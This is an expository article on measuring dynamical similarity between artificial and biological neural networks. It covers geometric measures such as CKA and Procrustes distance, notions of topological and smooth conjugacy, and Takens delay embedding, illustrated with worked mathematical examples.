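# Dynamical similarity measures for comparing the computations of neural networks

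## Networks as dynamical systems, and comparison by geometry

Dynamical similarity measures score how similar two systems are in the rules by which they change over time. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use them to compare neural networks, both artificial and biological. The input is usually a pair of recordings, each a table of the activity of many neurons at many moments. *Beyond Geometry*, a 2023 paper, introduced the best-known measure, dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), in response to geometric measures, which are older and remain more common. Geometric measures compare the arrangement of activity patterns and ignore the order in which the patterns occur.

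### Recurrent networks and the vocabulary of dynamics

In a recurrent neural network the neurons feed back on one another, so the activity at one moment depends on the activity a moment earlier. An update rule describes the whole process:

$$x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state, a list of every neuron's activity at time step $t$, and $u(t)$ is the external input. The function $F$ depends on the connection strengths, which training adjusts in an artificial network. In the simplest case the rule is linear, $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$, where the matrix $A$ determines how the current state affects the next one and $B$ determines how the input affects it.

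The set of all possible states is the state space, with one axis for each neuron. For two neurons it is a plane, and if they fire at 20 and 50 spikes per second, the state is the point (20, 50). Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state traces a path through this space, called a trajectory. "Dynamics" refers to the rule, not to any one trajectory.

A fixed point is a state that the rule does not change, so that $F(x^*, u) = x^*$. It is stable if nearby states move towards it. Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, gives an example with two units, each of which excites itself and inhibits the other. With no input, the circuit has three stable fixed points: both units silent, or either one firing at 100 spikes per second while the other is silent. If the first unit alone is active at less than 50 spikes per second, its activity dies away; above 50,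 it climbs to 100. A brief pulse can therefore move the circuit into a state that persists after the pulse ends, so the circuit can act as a simple memory.

Stable fixed points are the simplest attractors. An attractor, as Khona and Fiete (2021) define it in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The set can be larger than a point:

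- A line attractor is a continuous row of states, each of which stays put in the absence of input. The circuit that holds the eyes still behaves this way. A brief command shifts its state along the line, and the state then stays at its new position, even in the dark.
- A ring attractor is the same thing bent into a closed loop. In rodents, the position of the head-direction circuit on such a ring corresponds to the direction in which the animal is facing.
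- A limit cycle is a closed loop around which the state keeps moving. A network that produces a steady sine wave runs on one.

A ring attractor and a limit cycle can occupy the same circle in state space, but with no input, the state stays still on the ring attractor and keeps moving around the limit cycle.

Larger networks combine these elements. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to remember three independent bits, each +1 or −1. A representative network stored the eight possible memories as stable fixed points near the corners of a cube. Between the corners were saddle points, which are fixed points that attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. When an input arrived, these saddle points routed the activity from one memory to the next.

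A network's fixed points depend on its input, so the same network can have different fixed points under different constant inputs. While the input is constant, how the state changes depends only on the current state, and the system is autonomous. Brain circuits are never fully isolated from changing input, so Khona and Fiete use the term "effectively autonomous" for their dynamics during periods when the input neither varies in time nor favours some of the attractor's states over others.

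### Why researchers compare networks

One reason to compare networks is to judge a model of a brain circuit. Neuroscientists often train a recurrent network on a task that an animal also performs, and then ask whether the network works in the way the animal's brain does. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that many different internal processes can produce identical behaviour, so equal performance does not answer the question. A wiring diagram does not answer it either, because Miller shows that a two-unit circuit with the same pattern of excitation and inhibition has a single resting state at some connection strengths and oscillates at others. The remaining option is to compare the activity of the network with that of the brain.

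No two animals have the same neurons, so it is unreasonable to expect a model to match a brain exactly. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes comparing models to brains using only the kinds of mappings that align the brains of animals in the same population with each other.

Researchers also compare artificial networks with one another to find out whether separate training runs arrive at the same solution. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, number of neurons, regularization strength and random starting point. All of them reached low error, so researchers could not tell them apart by performance. Whether their dynamics differ also affects what neuroscientists can conclude from a match between model and brain. If every architecture ends up with the same dynamics on a given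 task, a match is expected and is poor evidence that the brain shares the model's architecture. If the dynamics differ between architectures, a match can help to rule some of them out. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* describes a similar comparison between animals, which performed equally well on a decision task but used different solutions, all built around a line attractor.

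A more practical reason is that the neurons in a recording change from day to day. In one imaging study of mice, *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex*, about 60% of the neurons were not active on every imaging day. To test whether the population as a whole had stayed the same, the researchers reduced each day's activity to a few dimensions and looked for a rotation that aligned one day's pattern with another's. The same problem arises in brain–computer interfaces, because a decoder fitted in one session has to keep working in the next. Researchers can also align activity across individuals. For *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, they recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys reaching for eight targets, kept the ten strongest dimensions of activity in each session, and aligned sessions from different animals.

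### The standard geometric measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the recordings from two networks, with one row for each neuron and one column for each time step. (In studies of vision, a column is often the response to one image.) Both networks receive the same inputs, so column 12 of $X$ corresponds to column 12 of $Y$. But neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other, so subtracting one table from the other is useless, and every measure has to ignore some differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts the measures by the transformations that leave their scores unchanged. Much of the disagreement over which measure to use is about which transformations those should be.

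**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares networks without matching their neurons. For each network, the analyst measures the distance between every pair of columns and enters it in a square table. The score is the correlation between the two tables. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that this makes it easy to compare a brain region with a model, or one species with another, because both tables refer to the same stimuli even when the neurons differ. With Euclidean distances, rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling the whole cloud of states does not change the score. A popular alternative distance, one minus the correlation between two patterns, discards each pattern's overall level of activity. If the analyst correlates ranks instead of values, only the ordering of the distances affects the score.

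**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** is a close relative. It replaces distances with inner products and normalizes the result to lie between 0 and 1. Once the mean activity of each neuron has been subtracted, its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|XY^\top\|_F^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F \, \|YY^\top\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, apart from a constant factor that cancels. CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. It also gives the most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so a direction with little variance hardly affects the score, even if the update rule depends on it strongly.

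**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ whose time courses correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations can be used as the score. The score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of $X$ or $Y$, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold and leaves others unchanged. One argument for this invariance is that if the next layer of a network reads the activity through a matrix of weights, changing those weights can undo any such transformation and keep the output the same.

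Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, think that this invariance goes too far. Gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar dominant directions, so the scale carries information. They also prove that a measure with this invariance can't distinguish networks when neurons outnumber data points. For example, if two networks each have 200 neurons and pass through 100 linearly independent states, some invertible matrix maps one set of states exactly onto the other, and CCA reports a perfect match whatever the networks were doing. The usual remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, before running CCA. SVCCA does this, and so did the analysis of the reaching monkeys. In Kornblith and colleagues'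 tests, CKA reliably matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting points, and CCA did not.

**Procrustes distance** moves one cloud of states onto the other as a rigid body and measures what is left over:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{C \in O(n)} \|X - CY\|_F$$

$O(n)$ is the set of orthogonal matrices, those with $C^\top C = I$. These are the rotations and reflections of $n$-dimensional space, including any reordering of the neurons. If the networks differ in size, the analyst first adds rows of zeros to the smaller table or reduces both to the same number of principal components. If $XY^\top$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the best $C$ is $UV^\top$.

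Procrustes distance ignores rotation and reflection. It ignores position only if the data are centered first, and overall scale only if both tables are normalized. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith et al., 2021) shows that it is a true metric. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, which means that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. RSA, CKA and CCA in their usual forms do not guarantee this, which makes them awkward for clustering large collections of networks.

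### What happens when time is shuffled

All four measures use time only as a label that says which column of $X$ goes with which column of $Y$. Shuffle the columns of both tables in the same way, and nothing changes. For Procrustes distance the proof takes one line. A shuffle multiplies each table on the right by a permutation matrix $P$, and for any $C$

$$\|XP - CYP\|_F = \|(X - CY)P\|_F = \|X - CY\|_F$$

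because moving the columns of a matrix around does not alter the sum of its squared entries. Every candidate $C$ scores exactly what it scored before, so the minimum is the same too. In CKA the permutation cancels, since $XP(YP)^\top = XPP^\top Y^\top = XY^\top$. The two RSA tables have their rows and columns rearranged identically, and the correlations in CCA do not depend on the order of the samples.

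Suppose a network's state moves around a circle by 45 degrees at each step, visiting eight points before it returns to the start. A second network does the same on a circle that is tilted in its own state space. The Procrustes distance between them is zero. If we reorder both recordings so that the states appear at 0, 135, 270, 45, 180, 315, 90 and 225 degrees, the distance is still zero, but the recordings now describe a different system, which turns by 135 degrees at each step and oscillates three times as fast. Applying the same random shuffle to both recordings would also leave the distance at zero.

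Geometric measures can still detect some differences in timing. If only one of the two recordings is shuffled, the columns no longer correspond and the Procrustes distance normally rises. But it also rises when the two clouds of states have different shapes, so the distance alone cannot distinguish the two cases. An analyst can restore some of the timing information by hand. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note, for example, that each response may be described by its energy in different frequency bands. The comparison then depends on which features the analyst chooses.

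Geometric measures take little compute, and they may be all that is needed for a network that responds to each image with one fixed pattern. In a recurrent network, however, the computation lies in how each state leads to the next. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) objects that geometry compares the shapes of trajectories, not the rules that generate them. Two recordings may form the same circle even though one system comes to rest at points on the circle and the other keeps moving around it. Two networks may also follow equivalent rules but trace different shapes, because one bends the circle in a way that no rotation can undo. Comparing the computations of recurrent networks therefore requires testing whether the same rule produced both sets of states.

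## What makes two dynamical systems equivalent

Two trained networks almost never have the same update rule, because their neurons and connection strengths differ. Equivalence therefore has to mean having the same rule up to a relabelling of states. Mathematicians have several definitions of this kind, which differ mainly in the relabellings they allow. The central one is topological conjugacy, which *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* describes as a precise definition of dynamical equivalence.

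### Topological conjugacy

Let $f$ and $g$ be the update rules of two autonomous systems, with state spaces $X$ and $Y$. A topological conjugacy is a map $h$ from $X$ to $Y$ that is continuous, has a continuous inverse, and satisfies

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x,$$

or $h \circ f = g \circ h$ for short. On the left, the system $f$ runs for one step and $h$ then relabels the result. On the right, $h$ relabels the starting state and $g$ then runs for one step. If the two sides agree for one step, they agree for any number, because $h(f(f(x))) = g(h(f(x))) = g(g(h(x)))$, and so on. So $h$ carries every trajectory of $f$ onto a trajectory of $g$, step for step.

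Several properties carry over with the trajectories. If $x^*$ is a fixed point of $f$, then $g(h(x^*)) = h(f(x^*)) = h(x^*)$, so $h(x^*)$ is a fixed point of $g$. The inverse of $h$ maps fixed points of $g$ to fixed points of $f$ in the same way, so the two systems have equally many. The same argument works for cycles of any given length. Stability also carries over because $h$ is continuous, so that if states near $x^*$ converge to it, their images converge to $h(x^*)$. Attractors keep their topology too. A continuous, invertible relabelling can bend or stretch a ring, but it cannot cut the ring into a line or shrink it to a point. However, the distances, angles and variances that the geometric measures depend on can change.

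Godara and colleagues define conjugacy with a bijection, a one-to-one matching of states, and do not mention continuity, although the relabellings in their experiments are all smooth. Continuity matters because without it the rules $x \to 0.5x$ and $x \to 2x$ would be equivalent, even though every state decays to zero under the first and every state except zero runs off to infinity under the second. The function $h(x) = 1/x$, with $h(0) = 0$, matches the number line one-to-one with itself and satisfies the required equation, since $h(0.5x) = 2/x = 2h(x)$ for nonzero $x$, but it is discontinuous at zero.

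Conjugacy also depends on which states count as part of the system. The two rotations from the shuffling example, by 45 and 135 degrees per step, are not conjugate on the whole circle, because a continuous relabelling of the circle can reverse a rotation's direction but cannot otherwise change the angle turned per step. They are conjugate if the state space is only the eight points that the state visits, because both are then cycles of length eight and continuity puts no constraint on isolated points. A finite recording therefore cannot establish or rule out conjugacy unless the analyst assumes something about how the rule acts on unrecorded states.

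### Stricter and looser relations

Other definitions keep the same equation but allow fewer relabellings, or relax one of the conditions on $h$ or on timing.

| Relation | What the relabelling may do | What the two systems share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal conjugacy | Rotate and reflect | Distances and angles between states |
| Linear conjugacy | Apply any invertible matrix | Straight lines and planes |
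| Smooth conjugacy | Bend the space, and stretch it by a finite, nonzero factor | Rates of growth and decay at fixed points |
| Topological conjugacy | Stretch or compress without limit | Number and stability of fixed points; periods of cycles |
| Orbital equivalence | Also change the speed of motion along each path | Paths and their direction |
| Semi-conjugacy | Merge several states into one | Only the trajectories that survive the merging |

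Each relation from orthogonal down to topological conjugacy includes the ones above it, so two systems that are orthogonally conjugate are also topologically conjugate. Orbital equivalence and semi-conjugacy loosen different conditions, so neither is a weaker version of the other.

Orbital equivalence applies to systems in continuous time, where the rule gives a velocity at each state: $\dot{x} = f(x)$ and $\dot{y} = g(y)$. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024), in *DFORM*, use its smooth form, which requires a smooth, smoothly invertible $h$ and a positive function $c(x)$ such that

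$$J_h(x)\, f(x) = c(x)\, g(h(x)).$$

Here $J_h$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$, which converts velocities in one space into velocities in the other. If $c(x) = 1$ everywhere, the systems are smoothly conjugate. Otherwise they follow corresponding paths, but their relative speed may vary from place to place. If $h$ and its inverse only have to be continuous, the relation is called topological equivalence. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Equivalence of dynamical systems*, defines it as a matching of orbits that preserves the direction of time. Kuznetsov (2023), in *Topological Equivalence, Bifurcations, and Structural Stability of Dynamical Systems*, notes that it loses some information about timing. For example, a network that produces a sine wave at 1 hertz can be orbitally equivalent to one that produces it at 2 hertz, but the two cannot be conjugate, because conjugacy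 preserves the period.

Semi-conjugacy is useful when the two state spaces differ in dimension. No continuous, invertible map exists between spaces of different dimension, so a network of 100 neurons cannot be topologically conjugate to one of 200 on their full state spaces. Researchers can restrict the comparison to a low-dimensional attractor inside each network, or they can let $h$ map several states to one. For example, a system that stores three bits independently is semi-conjugate to one that stores a single bit, through a map that discards the other two. Mezić (2017), in *Koopman Operator Spectrum and Data Analysis*, includes such maps under the broader term "factor conjugacy".

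Semi-conjugacy is not symmetric, and it can hold trivially. Every system is semi-conjugate to a system with a single unchanging state, since $h$ can map every state to that one. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, had to avoid this problem when they trained one "meta-model" to emulate every network in a population. They also trained maps, not necessarily invertible, from the meta-model's hidden states to those of each network. They rejected maps in the opposite direction because training might have shrunk everything to zero and left the meta-model with trivial dynamics.

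### Two contractions that are conjugate but not smoothly conjugate

The difference between topological and smooth conjugacy already appears in systems with one variable. Let $f(x) = 0.5x$ and $g(x) = 0.8x$. In both systems zero is the only fixed point, and every state decays towards it without changing sign. Define

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,|x|^a, \qquad a = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322.$$

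The exponent is chosen so that $0.5^a = 0.8$. It follows that

$$h(0.5x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\, 0.5^a\, |x|^a = 0.8\,h(x),$$

which is the conjugacy equation. The map is continuous, and so is its inverse, which raises $|x|$ to the power $1/a \approx 3.11$. From a start at 1, the states of $f$ are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and $h$ sends them to 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, exactly the states of $g$. The steps match one for one even though $g$ needs about 3.1 steps to halve its state and $f$ needs only one. The relabelling absorbs the difference by stretching the region around zero. The slope of $h$ is about 35 at $x = 0.001$ and about 3,800 at $x = 0.000001$, and it grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero.

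No cleverer choice of $h$ avoids this. Any conjugacy must send the fixed point of $f$ to the fixed point of $g$, so $h(0) = 0$. If $h$ is differentiable there, differentiating both sides of $h(0.5x) = 0.8\,h(x)$ at zero gives

$$0.5\,h'(0) = 0.8\,h'(0),$$

and therefore $h'(0) = 0$. But a map with zero slope at a point has no differentiable inverse there. The two systems are topologically conjugate and not smoothly conjugate.

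The same calculation shows that a smooth conjugacy preserves the slope at any fixed point of any one-dimensional map. In higher dimensions, it preserves the eigenvalues of the matrix of partial derivatives. *Differentiable conjugacies for one-dimensional maps* (2023) concludes that differentiable conjugacy preserves how fast nearby states converge or diverge, while topological conjugacy preserves only whether they do. For a cycle, the corresponding number is the multiplier, the product of the slopes at the states along it. Smoothly conjugate systems have the same multipliers, but the converse needs extra conditions. In *The Multipliers of Periodic Points in One-dimensional Dynamics*, Martens and de Melo (1997) prove the converse for certain single-humped maps of an interval that have neither an attracting cycle nor a Cantor set attractor.

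Suppose an analyst records both contractions and fits a linear rule to each. The fitted eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.8, so a score equal to their difference is 0.3, but a measure of topological conjugacy would have to return zero. Any score built on fitted eigenvalues is stricter than topological conjugacy in this respect. Godara and colleagues use contractions with these same two slopes as test systems and pair each with a smoothly relabelled copy. All four systems are topologically conjugate, and those with different slopes count as different only if relabellings must be smooth.

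The rule $x \to 2x$ is not topologically conjugate to either contraction, because its fixed point repels nearby states. The rule $x \to -0.5x$ belongs to another class. Its state shrinks at the same rate as under $x \to 0.5x$ but switches sides of zero at every step. A continuous, invertible map of the line that fixes zero sends each half of the line to a half, so it cannot turn a sequence that alternates between sides into one that stays on the same side. Topological conjugacy sorts the rules $x \to \lambda x$ into seven classes: the values of $\lambda$ below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1, plus the single values −1, 0 and 1. Under smooth conjugacy, each value of $\lambda$ forms its own class.

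### Linear systems with many variables

Suppose that two systems follow the linear rules $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$ and $y(t+1) = By(t)$. They are linearly conjugate if some invertible matrix $C$ satisfies

$$B = CAC^{-1},$$

which means that $A$ and $B$ are the same matrix written in two bases. They then have the same eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue repeats, the converse also holds, so a comparison of eigenvalues settles the question.

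Orthogonal conjugacy requires $C$ to be a rotation or reflection, and it can separate systems whose eigenvalues agree. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $B$ both have eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, so they are linearly conjugate. Under $A$ every state shrinks at every step, but under $B$ the state $(0, 1)$ moves to $(3, 0.8)$, more than three times as far from the origin, before it eventually decays. No rotation can remove this temporary growth. Whether the growth is part of the computation or only a result of the choice of coordinates depends on what the analyst takes the coordinates to mean. If they are firing rates, the activity of the circuit really does increase threefold.

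Topological conjugacy is far looser. For linear systems in continuous time, $\dot{x} = Ax$, suppose that no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. Such a system is hyperbolic: along every direction the state either decays or grows. Two hyperbolic flows are topologically conjugate exactly when they have the same number of stable directions and the same number of unstable ones. Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory IIIb*, describe how to build $h$: find one map for the stable directions and another for the unstable ones, and add the results. In 32 dimensions there are therefore only 33 classes. (In discrete time the signs also matter, as $x \to -0.5x$ shows.)

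A decaying oscillation can disappear under topological conjugacy. Suppose one flow shrinks the distance $r$ from the origin as $e^{-t}$ along straight lines, and another shrinks it at the same rate while the angle $\theta$ increases by one radian per unit of time. The map from $(r, \theta)$ to $(r, \theta - \ln r)$ carries the straight paths onto the spirals and preserves their timing. It winds infinitely often around the origin and is not differentiable there, as Chen and colleagues point out for such pairs. Topological conjugacy thus preserves the period of a sustained oscillation but not the frequency of a decaying one.

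These results also apply to nonlinear systems near hyperbolic fixed points. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Poggio and colleagues use to study training by gradient descent, the flow there is topologically conjugate to its linear approximation. So any two continuous-time networks of 100 neurons are topologically conjugate near hyperbolic stable fixed points, whatever tasks they perform. Topological conjugacy is informative only about how fixed points, cycles and their basins of attraction are arranged across the state space.

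### Does conjugacy capture "the same computation"?

Godara and colleagues argue that conjugacy formalizes what people mean when they call two systems equivalent, because it ignores the coordinates that describe the states and compares only the transition rule. This is a good argument for networks, where the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary and training can produce differently bent versions of the same attractor. Conjugacy is also transitive. If network 1 is conjugate to network 2, and network 2 to network 3, then networks 1 and 3 are conjugate. It therefore sorts networks into classes without anyone having to decide where to draw the boundaries. Cotler and colleagues rely on this when they speculate that networks their method groups together are conjugate to one another.

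But the equation $h \circ f = g \circ h$ does not include outputs. Two networks can store a bit with identical dynamics while one outputs the bit and the other always outputs zero. Few people would say they perform the same computation. Cotler and colleagues score agreement between outputs separately from agreement between hidden states. In their test on image classifiers, which treated successive layers as time steps, networks trained on different amounts of data formed clearly separate groups when the score included outputs, but the researchers could not detect this separation using hidden states alone.

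Inputs are missing as well. The rules $x \to 0.5x + u$ and $x \to 0.5x$ are identical when the input $u$ is zero, but only $x \to 0.5x + u$ responds to anything. Cotler and colleagues write a version of conjugacy for recurrent networks in which one relabelling has to work for every input:

$$h(F(x,u)) = G(h(x),u) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } u.$$

This is a much stronger requirement. With an input added, the two contractions become $F(x,u) = 0.5x + u$ and $G(x,u) = 0.8x + u$. Setting $x = 0$ gives $h(u) = 0.8\,h(0) + u$, and setting $u = 0$ as well gives $h(0) = 0$. So $h(u) = u$ for every $u$, which makes $h$ the identity. Then $0.5x$ would have to equal $0.8x$, which is true only at $x = 0$. The contractions are therefore not topologically conjugate when they share an input, even though they are without one. Ten steps after a brief input, the first system retains about 0.1% of it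 and the second about 11%, a difference that is part of the computation in a circuit that accumulates evidence.

Whether speed matters depends on the question. A researcher studying short-term memory will want to preserve decay rates, which topological conjugacy does not do. But a researcher asking whether an animal uses the same mechanism for slow and fast versions of a movement will want to ignore the period, and even topological conjugacy is too strict for that. Godara and colleagues call conjugacy a strong notion of equivalence and accept that other scientific goals may need weaker ones. These examples suggest that topological conjugacy can also be too weak, and that a claim of conjugacy is incomplete unless the researcher specifies which kind.

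Another problem is that equivalence is all or nothing. The rules $x \to 0.99x$ and $x \to 1.01x$ fall into different classes, although after ten steps from 1 their states are still only 0.90 and 1.10. The rules $x \to 0.99x$ and $x \to 0.01x$ fall into the same class. Chen and colleagues point out that systems on either side of a bifurcation, a parameter value at which a system's qualitative behaviour changes, can have very similar velocities and still not be equivalent. Most of the networks they trained to remember a location on a circle developed a ring of slowly changing states that connected several stable fixed points. The number of fixed points varied between networks, which rules out conjugacy. Under noise, however, the states of many of these networks spread around the whole ring, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such networks may be functionally equivalent.

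To obtain a graded score, Chen and colleagues search numerically for the best relabelling, then average the cosine of the angle between the two systems' directions of motion. A score of 1 means the directions agree perfectly. For 32-dimensional linear systems with real eigenvalues, a strict definition would count two systems as equivalent only if all their eigenvalues had matching signs. The average score was 0.98 for such pairs, 0.84 when three quarters of the signs matched, and 0.52 when half did.

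To compute such a score, the analyst must choose how to measure the mismatch, which relabellings to search, and which states to sample, because the definition of equivalence does not specify them. When one system had a single fixed point and the other had three, the search sometimes squeezed all the simpler system's trajectories into a small region where the two agreed, which produced a high similarity score. Chen and colleagues therefore sample from both systems' state spaces and keep the lower score. The score also depends on which relabellings are permitted. Among pairs of linear systems that were all topologically equivalent, the average score fell from 0.98 for pairs related by a rotation or reflection to 0.92 for pairs that shared only the signs of the real parts of their eigenvalues. The search allows only maps that stretch and compress by bounded amounts, but some pairs in the second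 group need a relabelling that is not differentiable at the fixed point.

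## Reconstructing the state from delayed measurements

An update rule acts on the whole state, but a recording rarely contains all of it. An electrode array picks up a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit, and even a single neuron has variables that the electrode misses. Singhal, Kiss and Li (2025), in *NIPS*, give the example of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard four-variable description of a spiking neuron. Experimenters can often measure only one variable in such systems.

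When some variables are missing, the current values of the measured ones may not be enough to determine their next values. Suppose a state moves around a unit circle by 45 degrees at each step, and we record only its horizontal coordinate. When this coordinate is 0.71, the state may be at 45 or 315 degrees. The next measurement is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so we can't predict it from the current measurement alone. The previous measurement tells us which case we are in, because it was 1 if the state is now at 45 degrees and 0 if it is at 315.

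Delay embedding applies this remedy in general. In place of the unknown state, the analyst uses a vector of current and past measurements,

$$z(t) = \big(y(t),\; y(t-\tau),\; \dots,\; y(t-(p-1)\tau)\big),$$

where $y$ is the measurement, $\tau$ is the spacing in time steps, and $p$ is the number of delays, counting the current value as one of them.

### Takens' theorem

Takens proved in 1981 that such vectors can stand in for the full state. According to *Delay Embedding of Periodic Orbits Using a Fixed Observation Function* (2017), Aeyels reached similar results independently. Gutman (2015), in *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable*, states the conditions precisely. The state space is a compact manifold of dimension $d$, such as a circle ($d=1$) or the surface of a doughnut ($d=2$). The update rule $f$ is invertible, and both $f$ and its inverse are twice differentiable.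 The observable $h$, also twice differentiable, assigns one number to each state. Then for generic $f$ and $h$, the map

$$\Phi(x) = \big(h(x),\; h(f(x)),\; \dots,\; h(f^{2d}(x))\big)$$

is an embedding, which means that it is smooth, sends different states to different vectors, and has a smooth inverse on its image. This version looks forward in time, but since $f$ is invertible, past values work equally well. The theorem also assumes that the measurements contain no noise and that nothing outside the system influences it.

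The number $2d+1$ comes from counting equations and unknowns. A pair of states has $2d$ coordinates, and their delay vectors coincide only if every entry matches, which gives one equation per entry. With more than $2d$ equations, there is usually no solution except the trivial one in which the two states are the same. For example, a closed curve drawn in a plane may cross itself in a way that no small adjustment removes, but in three dimensions a small adjustment separates the strands. The count guarantees that $2d+1$ is enough, but *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (Kamb, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) notes that fewer delays often suffice.

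When the theorem holds, the delay vectors have their own update rule, $G = \Phi \circ f \circ \Phi^{-1}$, which rearranges to $\Phi \circ f = G \circ \Phi$, the conjugacy equation with $\Phi$ as the relabelling. Because $\Phi$ and its inverse are smooth, the reconstruction is smoothly conjugate to the original system. *Stabilizing Embedology* (Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues, 2016) lists the properties an analyst can therefore compute from the delay vectors alone: the number and types of fixed points and periodic orbits, the dimension of the attractor, and its Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which nearby states separate. It also follows that two networks are smoothly conjugate exactly when their reconstructions are, whichever neurons the experimenters recorded. This is the main justification for comparing the dynamics of partly observed systems.

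The map from states to delay vectors need not preserve distances, so it may place nearby states far apart and distant states close together. Eftekhari and colleagues point out that a little noise in a delay vector can then correspond to an arbitrarily large error in the state. Recordings of different neurons in the same network can also produce differently shaped copies of its attractor, because the map can distort distances differently for each recording.

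### When the conditions fail

"Generic" means that the exceptions are rare in a topological sense, and every pair of $f$ and $h$ has good pairs arbitrarily close to it. This is of little help to an experimenter who cannot adjust the brain's update rule. Gutman's own theorem holds $f$ fixed and varies only the observable, but it also requires that, for every $n$ up to $2d$, the states that return to themselves within $n$ steps form a set of dimension less than $n/2$.

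Ring attractors violate this condition. With no input, every state on the ring is a fixed point, so the set of states that return after one step has dimension 1, above the limit of 1/2. For example, a head-direction neuron fires at the same rate for two directions, one on each side of its preferred direction. While the state stays still, every past value equals the current one, so a longer history can't distinguish the two directions. Recording a second neuron with a different preferred direction helps.

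Symmetry causes a similar problem. Deyle and Sugihara (2011), in *Generalized Theorems for Nonlinear State Space Reconstruction*, use the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations whose attractor has two lobes. Delays of the coordinate $x$ reproduce both lobes. Delays of $z$ place one lobe on top of the other, because the lobes are symmetric and $z$ takes the same values on both. Delays of a neuron's activity would also merge two memories if the neuron responded identically to both values of a stored bit. Deyle and Sugihara prove that an analyst can combine delays of several measured variables, and in the Lorenz system a combination of two coordinates separates the lobes again.

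An observable must also depend, directly or through the dynamics, on every part of the system. If a circuit has two unconnected groups of neurons, no history of one group will reveal the state of the other.

### A cosine as a worked example

Let the measurement be $x(t) = \cos(\omega t)$, the horizontal coordinate of a state that turns by an angle $\omega$ at each step. Two successive values satisfy

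$$x(t)^2 - 2\cos(\omega)\,x(t)\,x(t-1) + x(t-1)^2 = \sin^2\omega,$$

which is the equation of an ellipse, provided that $\omega$ is not a multiple of 180 degrees. The original circle has come back as a stretched copy, with each state at its own point. The identity $\cos(\omega(t+1)) + \cos(\omega(t-1)) = 2\cos(\omega)\cos(\omega t)$ gives the rule for the next value:

$$x(t+1) = 2\cos(\omega)\,x(t) - x(t-1).$$

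At 45 degrees the coefficient $2\cos\omega$ is about 1.41, so the values 1 and 0.71 lead to $1.41 \times 0.71 - 1 = 0$, as they should. In matrix form,

$$\begin{pmatrix} x(t+1) \\ x(t) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cos\omega & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x(t) \\ x(t-1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 2\cos(\omega)\lambda + 1 = 0$, so they are $e^{i\omega}$ and $e^{-i\omega}$. Their magnitude is 1, so the oscillation neither grows nor decays, and their angle gives the rotation per step. The original rotation has the same eigenvalues, so the two rules are linearly conjugate. But they are orthogonally conjugate only when $\omega$ is 90 or 270 degrees, which make the ellipse a circle. A comparison that allows only rotations and reflections could therefore show a difference between a system and its reconstruction.

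Without the delay, a linear rule can only multiply $x(t)$ by a constant. Over whole cycles the best constant is $\cos\omega$, which is 0.71 when $\omega$ is 45 degrees, so the fitted rule describes a signal that decays to zero without oscillating. Adding channels does not necessarily help. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2013) considers a standing wave, in which every channel carries a multiple of the same cosine. The regression finds one real eigenvalue and no oscillation, however many channels there are, and random noise does not fix this. Appending one time-shifted copy of the measurements recovers the correct frequency.

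In this example two delays both recover the state and make its dynamics linear, but the two purposes can require different numbers. Suppose that the measurement is $\cos(\omega t) + \cos(2\omega t)$. The state still moves around a closed loop, so Takens' theorem asks for three delays. A linear rule generally needs four, two for each frequency. More generally, any signal that repeats every $P$ steps obeys the linear rule $x(t+1) = x(t-P+1)$, so $P$ delays are always enough to make a limit cycle linear, no matter how nonlinear the network that produces it. (The rule describes motion on the cycle and not the approach to it.)

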